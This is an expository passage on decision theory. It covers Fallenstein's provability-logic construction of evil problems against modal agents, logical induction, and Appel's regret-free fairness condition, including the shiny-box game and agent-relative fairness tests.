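The description of the game has a more serious problem. Omega simulates an agent facing "this problem", in which Omega has already run a simulation. If what Omega tells the simulated agent is also true, that simulation must contain another, and so on without end. One commenter thought a causal agent facing the XDT game built against causal agents would have no definite choice, because it could never finish working out what Omega's simulation did. Another asked for serious mathematics and compared the game with Gödel's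 self-referring sentences, which logicians have to construct before they can reason about them. Fallenstein's version supplies such a construction for the game.

### Enough provability logic for the argument

Fallenstein writes agents and games in provability logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, logicians use this logic to investigate what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability. It grew out of results by Kurt Gödel in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1953, and its usual version, GL, is named after them.

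The argument uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The formula □φ means that PA proves φ, ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true, and ⊥ stands for a contradiction. So □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove ¬□⊥ if PA is consistent. The argument assumes that everything PA proves is true, so ¬□⊥ is true but PA can't prove it.

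The other tool is the fixed-point theorem, which deals with statements that refer to themselves. Suppose we want a statement A that is equivalent to "PA does not prove A":

A ↔ ¬□A

This has the solution ¬□⊥, but A ↔ ¬A has none, because no statement is equivalent to its own negation. If A appears on the right-hand side only inside boxes, the theorem guarantees a solution, and GL proves that any two solutions are equivalent.

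### Agents and games as formulas

A modal agent with m actions is a list of formulas A₁, …, Aₘ, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i. GL must prove that exactly one of them is true. With two actions, the agent (⊤, ⊥) always takes action 1. The agent (¬□⊥, □⊥) takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. Since PA is consistent, this agent also takes action 1, but PA can't prove that it does.

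A modal game is a list of formulas P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), where a stands for the agent's list of actions. Pⱼ(a) means that the agent gets outcome j, and exactly one of the formulas must be true. Outcomes are numbered from best to worst.

A modal decision procedure is a list of formulas T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), where u stands for the outcomes of the game and may appear only inside boxes. An agent can therefore act on what PA proves about the game, but it can't run the game. The game may run the agent, so if the agent could also run the game, neither computation would finish.

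To find what procedure T does in game P, we put each into the other's slot and solve:

A ↔ T(P(A))

Everything that T refers to is inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem applies. Every modal procedure therefore takes a definite action in every modal game, with no endless series of simulations.

A game is provably extensional if GL proves the following for all a and b:

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

In words, GL proves that the game is action-determined. We can guarantee this by writing the game so that the symbol *a* never appears inside a box (□), since the game then depends only on what the agent does. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor can be written this way because the predictor can run the agent.

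Other games fail the condition. In one, a host pays out only if PA proves that the player takes action 1. The agents (⊤, ⊥) and (¬□⊥, □⊥) both take action 1, but only the first gets paid, because PA easily proves that it takes action 1 and doesn't prove this of the second. The host rewards players for being easy to reason about, so this game isn't even action-determined.

### Building the evil problem

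The evil problem for a procedure T compares the player's action with T's own action in that same game. A player who does something different gets the best outcome, and a player who does the same gets the second-best. For two lists of actions a and b, let:

F₁(a, b) = ¬(a ↔ b)

F₂(a, b) = (a ↔ b)

If there are other outcomes, they never occur, so their formulas are ⊥. The two actions either agree or don't, so exactly one of the formulas is true. Fallenstein then constructs the game as follows.

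1. Find a list B such that B ↔ T(F(B, B)). The fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is one, because T keeps everything inside boxes.
2. Let the game be P(a) = F(a, B). By this point B is a fixed list of formulas, and the player's action a appears outside all boxes. The game is therefore provably extensional.
3. Work out what T does in this game, which means solving A ↔ T(F(A, B)). Step 1 shows that B is a solution, and GL proves that all solutions are equivalent. So B is T's action.
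4. An agent running T therefore matches B and gets the second-best outcome. An agent that always takes some other action gets the best.

The loss can be as large as we like; for example, the outcomes could be $1,000,000 and $1. The construction needs only two actions and two outcomes, and it works against every modal procedure. Requiring a proof that equal actions bring equal outcomes therefore doesn't exclude evil problems. If F, the class of fair games, includes all provably extensional ones, then no modal procedure can be the D of the optimality claim.

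### How modal updateless decision theory loses

Vladimir Slepnev devised a modal form of updateless decision theory, which I will call the basic agent. Its search matters for both theorems.

The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the actions in order. At each step, it checks whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". It takes the first action with such a proof, or action 1 if there is none. No ordinary program could carry out all of these checks, so the theory assumes an agent that can always tell whether a proof exists.

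This basic agent's own evil problem can have just two actions and two outcomes. The game compares the agent with itself, so PA proves that the agent gets the second-best outcome whatever it does. The agent's search goes as follows:

| Statement | Does PA prove it? |
| --- | --- |
| If I take action 1, I get the best outcome | No |
| If I take action 2, I get the best outcome | No |
| If I take action 1, I get the second-best outcome | Yes |

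The first "no" holds because PA proves that this agent never gets the best outcome. If PA proved that action 1 leads to the best outcome, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. But the agent would take action 1 on finding that proof, so PA would have proved something false. The same reasoning rules out a proof for action 2. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes action 2 gets the best.

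An informed agent runs the same search in the same game, but uses PA plus one true axiom: "the basic agent takes action 1 in this game." PA can't prove this axiom by itself. If it could, it would also prove that the basic agent doesn't take action 2, and the table ruled out such a proof. The game compares the informed agent's action with the basic agent's. The informed agent finds no proof that action 1 leads to the best outcome, for the same reason as before. But it does find a proof for action 2, because by the axiom the basic agent takes action 1, and action 2 is different. It therefore takes action 2 and gets the best outcome.

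### A true axiom for every game

Fallenstein's companion theorem generalises this example. For every provably extensional game P, there is a true statement φ such that modal updateless decision theory gets the best outcome any agent can get in P if it searches for proofs in PA + φ. Fallenstein had earlier proved a similar result with Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares for agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length.

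We can still describe the agent in provability logic when it searches for proofs in PA + φ, because PA + φ proves a statement ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ. The agent can therefore check □(φ → ψ) instead of □ψ.

1. For each action i, let f(i) be the outcome of the agent that always takes action i. Since P is provably extensional, every other agent that takes action i also gets f(i).
2. Let j* be the best outcome on this list, and let i* be the first action that leads to it. No agent can do better than j*.
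3. Let φ be the full list of facts "action i leads to outcome f(i)", one for each action. Every item is true, so φ is true.
4. PA + φ proves "if I take action i*, I get outcome j*". If the agent takes i*, it acts like the agent that always takes i*, so by extensionality it gets the same outcome, which φ gives as j*.
5. The search therefore stops at this statement unless it has already stopped at an earlier one. Suppose it stopped earlier, at "if I take action i, I get outcome j". The agent would take action i, and since PA + φ proves only true things, it would get outcome j.
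6. The search covers better outcomes first, so j would be at least as good as j*. It can't be better, by step 2. If it were equally good, i would be an earlier action that leads to j*, but i* is the first such action. So the search stops at i*, and the agent gets j*.

Steps 1 and 4 use extensionality. Without it, we could not infer what an agent gets by taking action i* from the outcome for a different agent that always takes i*.

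In this proof, φ contains the answers to the game, which makes the result look rather trivial. A comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports a simplification by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff that uses much more general axioms. Here □ⁿ⊥ means ⊥ with n boxes in front of it. The statements ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥ and so on are all true, and each is stronger than the one before. For any modal formula with no slots left to fill, ¬□ⁿ⊥ settles the formula if n is large enough. The comment credits this fact to the work of the logician George Boolos. An agent with this axiom can therefore work out the list of outcomes for itself. In the example above, the consistency of PA is too weak to establish what the basic agent does, but ¬□□⊥ is strong enough.

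### The order of the quantifiers

The two theorems are compatible because their quantifiers come in different orders. Let T range over modal procedures, P over provably extensional games and φ over true statements:

∀T ∃P: T gets less than the best available outcome in P

∀P ∃φ: updateless decision theory with φ gets the best available outcome in P

The optimality claim would need a single procedure that works for every P, whereas the companion theorem lets φ depend on P. For any fixed φ, the updateless agent that uses it is a modal procedure and so has its own evil problem. A stronger axiom solves that game, but the resulting agent has a new evil problem, and so on. Adding all the axioms ¬□ⁿ⊥ at once would not end the series, since one could then write a game that refers to proofs in the enlarged system.

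Taken alone, the second line shows little more than that each game has some procedure that does best on it. The consistency axioms make the updateless result more informative. For any finite list of provably extensional games, we can take the largest n that any of them requires, and one updateless agent with the consistency axiom for that n does as well as possible in all of them. An agent that always takes action 1 fails if the list includes a game where action 2 is better.

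### What the weaker optimality leaves out

The theorem does not specify how strong an axiom the agent needs, and an agent that adds a false axiom in the hope of solving a hard game loses the guarantee. The theorem also assumes unlimited ability to find proofs. It does not cover games of chance or agents that randomise, because modal agents have no probabilities.

It also leaves out many games with predictors. A predictor who runs the agent fits the definition of provable extensionality, but one who has to prove what the agent will do generally doesn't. Patrick LaVictoire and Herreshoff found that no comparable result holds for such predictors. In their example, one host pays only if PA proves that the player takes action 1, and another pays only if PA proves that the player takes action 2. A player can easily get paid by either host by always taking the action that host wants, but no modal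 procedure gets paid by both.

To see why, suppose PA were inconsistent. It would then prove everything, so every boxed formula in the procedure would be true whichever host the agent faced, and the agent would take the same action with both. PA can prove this about any modal procedure. Now suppose some procedure gets paid by both hosts. Then PA proves that it takes action 1 with one host and action 2 with the other. From these facts, PA could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

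Each host treats agents that act alike differently if PA can predict only one of them, so one could call these games unfair. That standard would also exclude a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the box only after proving that the agent will take one box, which many one-boxers would want to count as fair. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* reports a related failure for an updateless agent that searches using a stronger theory at each step. In games that use a sufficiently strong theory to predict this agent, an agent that always takes the same action can do better.

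### Is the evil problem just a long calculation?

Paul Christiano, commenting on Fallenstein's work, first suggested that randomising would remove the difficulty. If the agent tossed a coin the game couldn't observe, then in an evil problem with two actions it would differ from its simulated counterpart half the time, and no rival could do better by predicting the simulated toss. Fallenstein answered with drnickbone's ten-box game, in which the prize depends on the agent's probabilities. With N boxes, an agent can't give the winning box a probability above 1/N, while a rival can choose it with certainty.

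Christiano replied that this game relies on a computational trick. To find the prize, the rival has to work out what the updateless agent would do and then respond, so it has to think for longer than the updateless agent does. Unsurprisingly, an agent with eleven years to think can beat one with ten. If someone told the updateless agent what the rival had chosen, it could choose the same box and do equally well. In Christiano's view, the rival wins because it knows more, which doesn't show that it decides better. He proposed the weaker standard that an updateless agent should do at least as well as any competitor whose choice it knows.

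The example with the basic agent supports him to some extent, since that agent lacked only one true axiom. Fallenstein also proved a version of his standard in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. In any provably extensional game, modal updateless decision theory does at least as well as a rival T if the updateless agent's axioms are true and prove both what T does and what T gets. The agent then has a proof that T's action leads to T's outcome, so its search stops at that outcome or one at least as good. However, a rival can win an evil problem without calculating anything. An agent that always takes action 2 beats the basic agent this way, and the optimality claim also covers the comparison between D and that rival.

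Christiano then found a harder case himself. It uses the same game with a simulated agent and two boxes, but Omega simulates an updateless agent that has been told that its causal rival takes both boxes. If this agent takes one box with probability p, the closed box is full with probability p, and the agent expects p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. It does best by setting p to 1, which gets it $1,000,000. The causal agent gets $1,001,000, which the updateless agent can't match even though it knows what its rival chose.

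Fallenstein's theorem doesn't apply here because it requires the agent to know what the rival does and to have a proof of what the rival gets, and the agent has no such proof. If its axioms proved that anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, it would take both boxes. But the simulated agent has the same axioms, so it would also take both, the closed box would be empty, and the axioms would be false. Extra thinking time wouldn't help, as long as Omega gives the simulated agent the same amount.

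## Fairness as the absence of regret

Fallenstein's modal agents can tell whether any proof exists, but they have no probabilities, so they can't guess what a program is likely to do. In 2016 researchers began to study agents that can. The optimality theorem they published for action-determined games was wrong. While trying to prove a replacement, Alex Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, came up with a different condition on games, which requires that the agent would not have done better by optimising for any other game.

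### Probabilities for mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory describes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. This reasoner can be unsure whether it will rain, but not whether the millionth digit of pi is even, because the answer follows from the definition of pi. Real agents are often unsure of such things. In a game with a predictor, an agent may have to guess the output of a program it has no time to run, and that program may be a copy of the agent.

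*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines the probabilities over time. In Peano arithmetic, these statements include claims about the outputs of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities. A process that meets the paper's standard is called a logical inductor.

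The standard comes from an analogy with a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price on a given day is the statement's probability. Roughly, no efficient trading strategy should be able to make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited sum. If the inductor kept pricing a recognisable family of statements at 30 cents although half of them turned out to be true, a trader could buy a share in each and gain an average of 20 cents per share indefinitely. A logical inductor therefore can't keep making this mistake. Andrew Critch, one of the inventors, called the result "a financial solution to the computer science problem of metamathematics", as quoted in *2016 in review* (2017), the annual report of his employer at the time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

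Besides probabilities, a logical inductor assigns expected values to unknown numbers, such as the payoff that a slow program will eventually print. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and its early estimates can be far off. Results about agents that use logical inductors therefore describe how well they do in repeated games as the number of turns grows.

### Embedders and the argmax agent

To use these expectations, the agent needs a description of the game in which it can try different actions. Appel (2018), in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, calls such a description an embedder. It is a function, possibly random, that takes an action and returns a payoff. Appel scales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, but this section uses dollars.

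Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor can be written as an embedder that uses the action twice, as the predictor's forecast and as the player's choice. It returns $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both. A causal theorist would prefer an embedder that uses the action only as the choice and takes the amount in the closed box, c, from elsewhere, so that it returns c for one box and c + $1,000 for both. The choice of embedder therefore settles much of the disagreement about Newcomb's problem before anyone calculates an expected payoff.

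Someone who designs a game can see what happens when different agents enter it. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* points out that an agent inside the game does not have this view. It takes one action and cannot directly observe what would have followed from another. Giving the agent an embedder means assuming that it has the designer's view.

An argmax agent has an embedder E and a finite list of strategies. On each turn, it asks its logical inductor how much each strategy would earn if put into E, and copies the strategy with the highest expectation. With only constant strategies on the list, such as "always take the left box", this means choosing the action that looks best in E:

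amₜ(E) = the action a that maximises Expₜ[Eₜ(a)]

Here t is the turn number, Eₜ(a) is the payoff E returns for a on that turn, and Expₜ is the inductor's expectation at that time. The agent only has to estimate E's output, not run E, so E can contain a program that runs the argmax agent and both computations will still finish.

Every game in this form is action-determined, because only the action goes into the slot.

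### The dominance theorem and the matching game

Asymptotic decision theory, developed in late 2016, was an attempt to build a whole decision theory out of these parts. Its authors claimed to have proved that the argmax agent dominates every strategy on its list. One agent, a, dominates another, b, on E if:

lim sup (t → ∞) of (1/t) × Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ [Eᵢ(b) − Eᵢ(a)] ≤ 0

The sum is how far a has fallen behind b after t turns, and dividing by t gives the average per turn. Dominance requires that this average shrink to zero or below in the long run. An agent that falls $1,000 behind its rival while it learns, and then keeps pace, still dominates that rival.

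The theorem is false, even though it covered only action-determined games, which the theory equated with fair games, and had several further restrictions. For example, payoffs had to vary continuously with the agent's behaviour, and each strategy had to settle into a fixed way of playing. According to Appel, these conditions excluded most games one could define, even the task of predicting a sequence of bits.

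In the original theory, the agent chose a probability for each move, and if two strategies looked equally good, it mixed them evenly. The proof correctly showed that the best strategies had equal expected payoffs in the limit. It then wrongly assumed that the agent's behaviour must come close to that of each of these strategies, and so earn the same payoff. Two strategies can have equal payoffs while choosing opposite moves, and a mixture of them may resemble neither.

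Appel's counterexample is a game in which the player has to make the same move as an opponent. The opponent chooses left with the same probability, p, as the player, but the two draw their moves independently. They match if both go left or both go right, and a match pays 1, so the expected payoff is:

p² + (1 − p)²

Always going left earns 1 per turn, and so does always going right. The argmax agent rates them equally and mixes them evenly, which earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Its expected reward is therefore 0.5 less than that of either constant strategy on every turn.

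Nobody in this game is trying to hurt the argmax agent. If the opponent's behaviour were fixed, mixing two equally good moves would be as good as playing either one, because the mixture's expected payoff would be a weighted average of theirs. Here the opponent's behaviour changes with the player's, so the mixture's expected payoff can differ from that average. The game is still action-determined if the choice of p counts as the action, since any two players with the same p have the same expected payoff.

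Appel also argued that evil problems like drnickbone's refute the theorem. A commenter objected that an evil problem's environment must contain the agent it is meant to punish, whereas the original theorem concerned the limit of a series of agents, each with a smaller margin of error than the last. There may be no program that computes this limit. The environment would have to contain one particular agent from the series, with no way to determine which margin of error to use, so it couldn't simulate the agent the theorem was about.

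Appel agreed that the evil problem doesn't work against the original theory, but gave a different reason, that the original agents could randomise. Appel thought the theory was wrong to assume perfect randomisation. In the rewrite, agents take a definite action, which may be to consult a random number generator in the environment whose output may be correlated with other things. The commenter replied that the limit would block the evil problem even if agents couldn't randomise, and suggested that some similar theorem might still be true, but agreed that the proof contained an error after Appel pointed to the faulty step. The matching game is therefore the counterexample to the theorem as published, while the evil problem works against the argmax agent of Appel's rewrite.

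The matching game is harmless to the rewritten agent. It takes either left or right, the embedder copies that move to the opponent, and the agent earns 1. The agent would earn only 0.5 if it used an independent random number generator, so it has no reason to use one.

### The shiny-box game

In Appel's evil problem, the player may take one of two boxes. Omega predicts which box a follower of some chosen decision theory would take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is blank and the other is shiny. The shiny box is worth $10 to the player even when empty, because it would look nice in their collection.

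Suppose the game takes place once and the players cannot randomise. A follower of the chosen theory can work out that whichever box it takes will contain no money, so it may as well take the shiny one, and it leaves with $10. Everyone else can follow the same reasoning, take the blank box and leave with $1,000. Like other evil problems, the game is action-determined.

Now let the game repeat, with Omega predicting the argmax agent on every turn. Write q for the probability that this agent takes the shiny box. The money is in the blank box whenever Omega predicts "shiny", and in the shiny box otherwise. The embedder therefore gives these expected payoffs:

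Blank box: $1,000 × q

Shiny box: $10 + $1,000 × (1 − q)

If q is high, the blank box looks better and the argmax agent switches to it. If q is low, the shiny box looks better and the agent switches back. The only stable value is the one at which the two boxes look equally good:

1,000q = 1,010 − 1,000q, so q = 1,010/2,000 = 0.505

The agent therefore takes the shiny box 50.5% of the time, and each box appears to be worth $505. Its inductor's estimates for the two boxes stay so close that the inductor can't predict which will be higher on a given turn, even though the agent isn't deliberately randomising. Omega has enough computing power to predict this, so it always empties the box the agent will take.

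| The argmax agent takes | Share of turns | The blank box pays | The shiny box pays | The agent gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shiny | 50.5% | $1,000 | $10 | $10 |
| Blank | 49.5% | $0 | $1,010 | $0 |
| Average over all turns | | $505 | $505 | $5.05 |

A player who always takes the blank box earns $505 a turn, and so does one who always takes the shiny box. The argmax agent earns $5.05 a turn, so it doesn't dominate either of them.

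Appel's post gives slightly different figures of 50.25% for the frequency, $502.50 for the apparent value of each box and $5.025 for the agent's earnings. These can't be right with a shiny box worth $10, though the error doesn't affect the argument. At a frequency of 50.25%, the blank box would look worth $502.50 but the shiny box $507.50, so the agent would take the shiny box more often.

Experience doesn't help the agent. After each turn, it can work out what the other box contained, and finds that taking that box would have paid at least $990 more. This is true because Omega had already placed the money and the embedder reports its position correctly. The estimates of $505 are accurate averages over all turns for a player whose action the argmax agent copies, but the agent takes the blank box on exactly the turns when that box is empty.

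*Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, an earlier critique of asymptotic decision theory, considers a diagnosis that fits this case well, namely that the agent expects to get any other agent's results by copying its strategy. The critique rejects this diagnosis for the game it discusses and blames the embedder instead, because the agent only uses the description it is given. The embedder is harder to blame in the shiny-box game, because it is right about what every constant player would earn.

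### The regret-free condition

Appel's proposed condition compares two versions of the argmax agent in the same environment. One optimises for the environment it is in, E, and the other optimises for a different embedder, F. The embedder E is regret-free if:

∀F: lim inf (t → ∞) of { Expₜ[Eₜ(amₜ(E))] − Expₜ[Eₜ(amₜ(F))] } ≥ 0

Here amₜ(E) is the action of the agent that optimises for E, and amₜ(F) is the action of the agent that optimises for F. Both actions go into E, which determines their payoffs, so F affects only the second agent's choice of action. Expₜ is again the logical inductor's expectation, so the difference is the expected gain on turn t from optimising for E instead of F.

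The lim inf is the lowest level that the difference keeps returning to in the long run. Requiring it to be at least zero allows the agent to do worse early on, while the inductor is still learning, but any later shortfall must shrink to zero. Finally, "∀F" means that the inequality must hold for every embedder F, however inaccurately F describes the environment.

A walker with an accurate map of a town should normally reach her destination at least as soon as she would have with a map of some other town. But if robbers wait on whatever route the accurate map recommends, she may be better off with the wrong map. According to Appel, an agent with this kind of regret would have gained from a delusion about the world, because the delusion would have broken the link between its actions and whatever is punishing them.

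An embedder E can fail this condition. The argmax agent for E takes the action with the highest expected payoff in E, but an agent with another target can still expect more, because the inductor evaluates "the blank box" and "whatever the argmax agent takes" separately. When the inductor can't predict which action the argmax agent will take, the two can have very different expected payoffs, even though the agent will in fact take one of the listed actions. If the inductor can predict the action and E treats it like any other, the condition holds.

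A game that pays $10 for X and nothing for Y passes the test, because the argmax agent learns to take X and an agent optimising for something else gets at most $10. Newcomb's problem also passes if the embedder uses the agent's action as both the forecast and the choice. The argmax agent then takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and optimising for another target would not earn it more.

Suppose instead that Omega forecasts what the argmax agent will do in Newcomb's problem, whoever is playing. Taking both boxes now looks $1,000 better whatever the forecast, so the argmax agent takes both, finds the closed box empty and gets $1,000. A player with another target who takes one box gets nothing. This embedder is also regret-free, although its argmax agent earns far less than in the other version. Passing the test shows that the agent couldn't have gained by optimising for something else within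 a given embedder, but not that the embedder describes Newcomb's problem correctly.

The shiny-box game fails. Let F be an embedder that pays for taking the blank box and for nothing else. The argmax agent for F takes the blank box on every turn. Put into the shiny-box game, this action has an expected payoff of $505, because Omega goes on predicting the argmax agent for E. That agent has an expected payoff of $5.05. The difference is:

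$5.05 − $505 = −$499.95

It stays there as play continues, so the lim inf is negative and the game is not regret-free. The definition therefore excludes a game that the action-determined standard allows.

The choice of F in this example works for any constant strategy. For each constant strategy on the agent's list, there is an embedder that rewards exactly that strategy on every turn. On a regret-free embedder, the argmax agent therefore expects to do at least as well in the long run as any of these strategies. This restores part of the dominance theorem's guarantee, but by making it a condition of fairness. The restored guarantee also applies to the inductor's expectations, whereas dominance applies to the payoffs that agents receive.

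### What the condition was for

Appel wanted the condition for a larger theorem about agents that don't know which embedder is correct. In asymptotic decision theory, such an agent starts with a finite list of embedders. It discards any embedder whose expected payoff, with the agent itself in the slot, differs from the payoff the agent expects in reality. From the rest, it chooses the embedder that predicts the highest score and acts as the argmax agent for it. A false embedder may pass the check, predict too high a score and cause the agent to choose badly.

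Appel conjectured that if all the embedders on the list are regret-free, the agent will do as well in the long run as the argmax agent for any embedder that keeps passing the check. An attempted proof shows how the regret-free condition helps. Suppose a false embedder F always predicts a payoff at least $1 higher than the true embedder E and every other rival do, so the agent follows F. A trader in the inductor's market can then do the following.

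1. Sell a share that pays whatever F returns for following F's advice, and buy one that pays whatever E returns for following the same advice. Since E is regret-free, following F's advice in E can't be worth more in the long run than following E's own. The trader therefore receives about $1 more than it spends.
2. Sell a share that pays whatever E returns for the agent's action, and buy one that pays whatever F returns for it. Both embedders passed the check against reality, so these two prices are nearly equal.
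3. Wait for the agent to act. It follows F's advice, so the shares from the two steps cancel out and the trader keeps the $1.

A trader can't repeat this forever against a logical inductor, so F can't stay clearly ahead of E. If E were not regret-free, F's advice might be worth more in E than E's own advice, and the trader might make no profit in step 1.

The argument doesn't cover cases where several embedders are nearly tied, because the trader then can't tell in advance which embedder the agent will follow. Appel tried bets that took effect only if the agent chose a particular embedder, but their prices could differ from the ones the proof needed. The conjecture later turned out to fail in a game of chicken, and *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) replaced it with a theorem that places further conditions on the embedders.

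### Omega predicts whoever is choosing

The regret-free condition excludes the shiny-box game but allows a close relative of it. In this version, Omega predicts the player who is actually choosing and puts the $1,000 in the box that this player won't take. The embedder uses the action twice, as Omega's prediction and as the player's choice. Its payoffs are simple:

Blank box: $0

Shiny box: $10

The argmax agent takes the shiny box on every turn and gets $10. An agent optimising for another embedder gets $10 if it also takes the shiny box and nothing if it takes the blank one. The argmax agent could not have earned more by optimising for another embedder, so the game is regret-free.

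When the argmax agent plays, it is both the agent Omega predicts and the one choosing, so Omega follows the same rule in both versions and the agent never finds the $1,000. The versions differ in what they offer other players. In the original, a player who isn't running the predicted procedure can collect money that Omega has placed out of that procedure's reach. In the new version, causal and evidential agents also get $0 or $10, and nobody can get the $1,000 by being a different sort of agent. Appel concludes that one should judge a decision theory by the new version, in which Omega penalises the theory of whoever is picking the boxes.

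The new version also passes the test of swapping names. The original contains a working copy of one procedure, so swapping that procedure with a rival changes who loses. The new version replaces the copy with the player's own action, which leaves no procedure to swap but also changes the game.

As in the similar game with $100 and two boxes, players would do better by randomising if Omega knew only their probabilities and drew its prediction from them. A player who takes the shiny box with probability q could then expect $2,010q − $2,000q², which peaks at about $505 when q = 0.5025. Any procedure could randomise this way. Appel's post wrongly gives this 50.25% for the original game.

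The regret-free condition excludes the original game, so a loss in that game does not count against the argmax agent. It is less clear whether this also holds for other procedures, because the condition's formula measures regret only for argmax agents.

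## Fairness relative to one agent, and the difficulty with simple agents

The regret-free condition excludes games that disadvantage the argmax agent, but not games that disadvantage other procedures in the same way. Appel concedes in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* that someone could build environments where a procedure other than argmax systematically earns less than argmax does. Such environments can satisfy the condition.

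### A test that favours the argmax agent

Let X be some other procedure, and aim the shiny-box game at it. Omega now predicts which box a follower of X would take, whoever is playing, and puts $1,000 in the other one. Suppose X settles for the shiny box and its $10. The embedder then gives these payoffs:

Blank box: $1,000

Shiny box: $10

The argmax agent's behaviour has no effect on either figure. Once its inductor has learned that X takes the shiny box, the argmax agent takes the blank one and gets $1,000 a turn, while X gets $10. The argmax agent couldn't earn more by optimising for any other embedder, so the game is regret-free.

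The condition therefore excludes the game when Omega predicts the argmax agent and admits it when Omega predicts X. This fails the test of neutrality, because swapping the two procedures changes the verdict. X would still do worse if it randomised. In the ten-box game where Omega predicts X, an agent that follows X and picks each box with equal probability wins a tenth of the time, while the argmax agent learns where the prize is and wins every time.

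Even drnickbone's first game, with the simulated timeless agent, is fair under the new definition, although that game helped to start the search for a better one. The argmax agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, which is the most anyone can get, so it has nothing to regret.

A supporter of X could write a rival condition by replacing argmax with X in the formula. The game aimed at X would then be unfair, since X would have earned $1,000 if it had believed a false description that led it to take the blank box. Nothing in the formula favours argmax over X. Appel used argmax because the theorem was about argmax.

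A related complaint appears in a comment on *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*. The post's theorem measures an agent's losses against what the argmax agent would earn in the true environment. According to the comment, this standard is useful only if no agent can do better than the argmax agent. Other agents may do better, so the comparison should include them.

### Two ways to make the condition relative

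Appel's remedy is to define fairness relative to a particular agent. A game could then be fair to one agent and unfair to another, and the shiny-box game aimed at X would be unfair to X. Appel immediately raises the problem that simple agents would call intuitively fair games "unfair relative to me".

The discussion ends with a promise of another post on the subject, which seems never to have appeared. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, published four weeks later, doesn't return to the question. The sequences listed on Diffractor's profile page are about updateless decision theory, bargaining, infra-Bayesianism (a generalisation of probability theory), and space colonisation.

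Appel doesn't write out the relative definition, and there are at least two ways to do it. For simplicity, the versions here cover only one-shot games without chance, in which the payoff depends only on the action. E(x) is the payoff of action x in game E, and A(E) is the action agent A takes when given a true description of E.

The delusion test puts A where the regret-free formula had argmax. A game E is fair to A if no false description would have led A to a better result:

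∀F: E(A(E)) ≥ E(A(F))

Here F is any description of a game with the same actions. A false description changes what A does, but E still determines the payoff. If E contains a simulation of A, the simulated agent still gets the true description.

The rival test compares A with other agents. A game E is fair to A if no other agent does better in it:

∀B: E(A(E)) ≥ E(B(E))

The delusion test is closer to Appel's formula, while the rival test is closer to the complaint that usually starts these discussions, that someone else got more money. In 2012, one commenter on drnickbone's games came close to the rival test by describing them as games in which the best one agent can do is not the best anyone can do.

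The rival test is stricter than the delusion test. For every action there is an agent that always takes it, so the rival test compares A's action with all the others, while the delusion test compares it only with actions that A would take under some description. So any game that is fair to A under the rival test is also fair to A under the delusion test.

The two tests agree if, for every action, some description of the game would lead A to take it. This holds for an argmax agent choosing among fixed actions, because for any action one can describe a game that rewards only that action. The difference between the tests matters a good deal for agents that mostly or entirely ignore the description they are given.

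### Four agents and three games

Consider four agents facing two boxes.

- The left-taker always takes the left box, whatever the description.
- The contrary agent takes whichever box the description makes out to be worse.
- The short reader takes the better box if the description is short. If it is long, the short reader gives up and takes the left box.
- The careful agent takes the better box whenever it can work out which one that is, however long this takes, and otherwise takes the left box.

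In the plain choice, the left box is empty and the right box holds $10. In the long sum, the description lists a thousand numbers and includes the rule that $10 is in the right box if their total is even and in the left box if it is odd. The total is even. In the targeted game, Omega predicts which box one particular agent would choose and puts $1,000 in the other, whoever is playing.

Appel's post contains no such cases. The verdicts below are worked out here from the two tests.

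| Agent | Game | Agent gets | Best available | Delusion test | Rival test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-taker | Plain choice | $0 | $10 | Fair | Unfair |
| Left-taker | Targeted at the left-taker | $0 | $1,000 | Fair | Unfair |
| Contrary agent | Plain choice | $0 | $10 | Unfair | Unfair |
| Short reader | Plain choice | $10 | $10 | Fair | Fair |
| Short reader | Long sum | $0 | $10 | Unfair | Unfair |
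| Careful agent | Long sum | $10 | $10 | Fair | Fair |
| Careful agent | Targeted at the careful agent | $0 | $1,000 | Unfair | Unfair |

Intuitively, the plain choice and the long sum are fair and the targeted games are not.

The left-taker shows Appel's problem most clearly under the rival test. In the plain choice, nobody has done anything to the left-taker. It takes the empty box, and the rival test counts the game as unfair because other agents take the full one. The delusion test correctly counts the plain choice as fair, but for a poor reason. The left-taker ignores every description, so no false description could have helped it. For the same reason, the delusion test counts the targeted game as fair to the left-taker, although Omega put the money in the right box because the left-taker wouldn't take it.

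The contrary agent fails the delusion test in the plain choice because a false description would help it. If it is falsely told that the $10 is in the left box, it takes the right box and finds the money. This agent always benefits from being misinformed, so the test classifies an ordinary game as unfair to it.

The short reader is a more serious case because it resembles real agents. It chooses sensibly within its limits, but the sum in this game is too long for it. It would have won the $10 if someone had given it a short false description with the money on the right, so the game is unfair under both tests. Yet anyone who can add could win this game. If the total had been odd, the short reader's default choice would have been correct and the game would have been fair to it, so whether the game counts as fair depends on luck. Raising the limit from a hundred numbers to a trillion would make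 the problem rarer but not remove it, because every physical computer has some limit.

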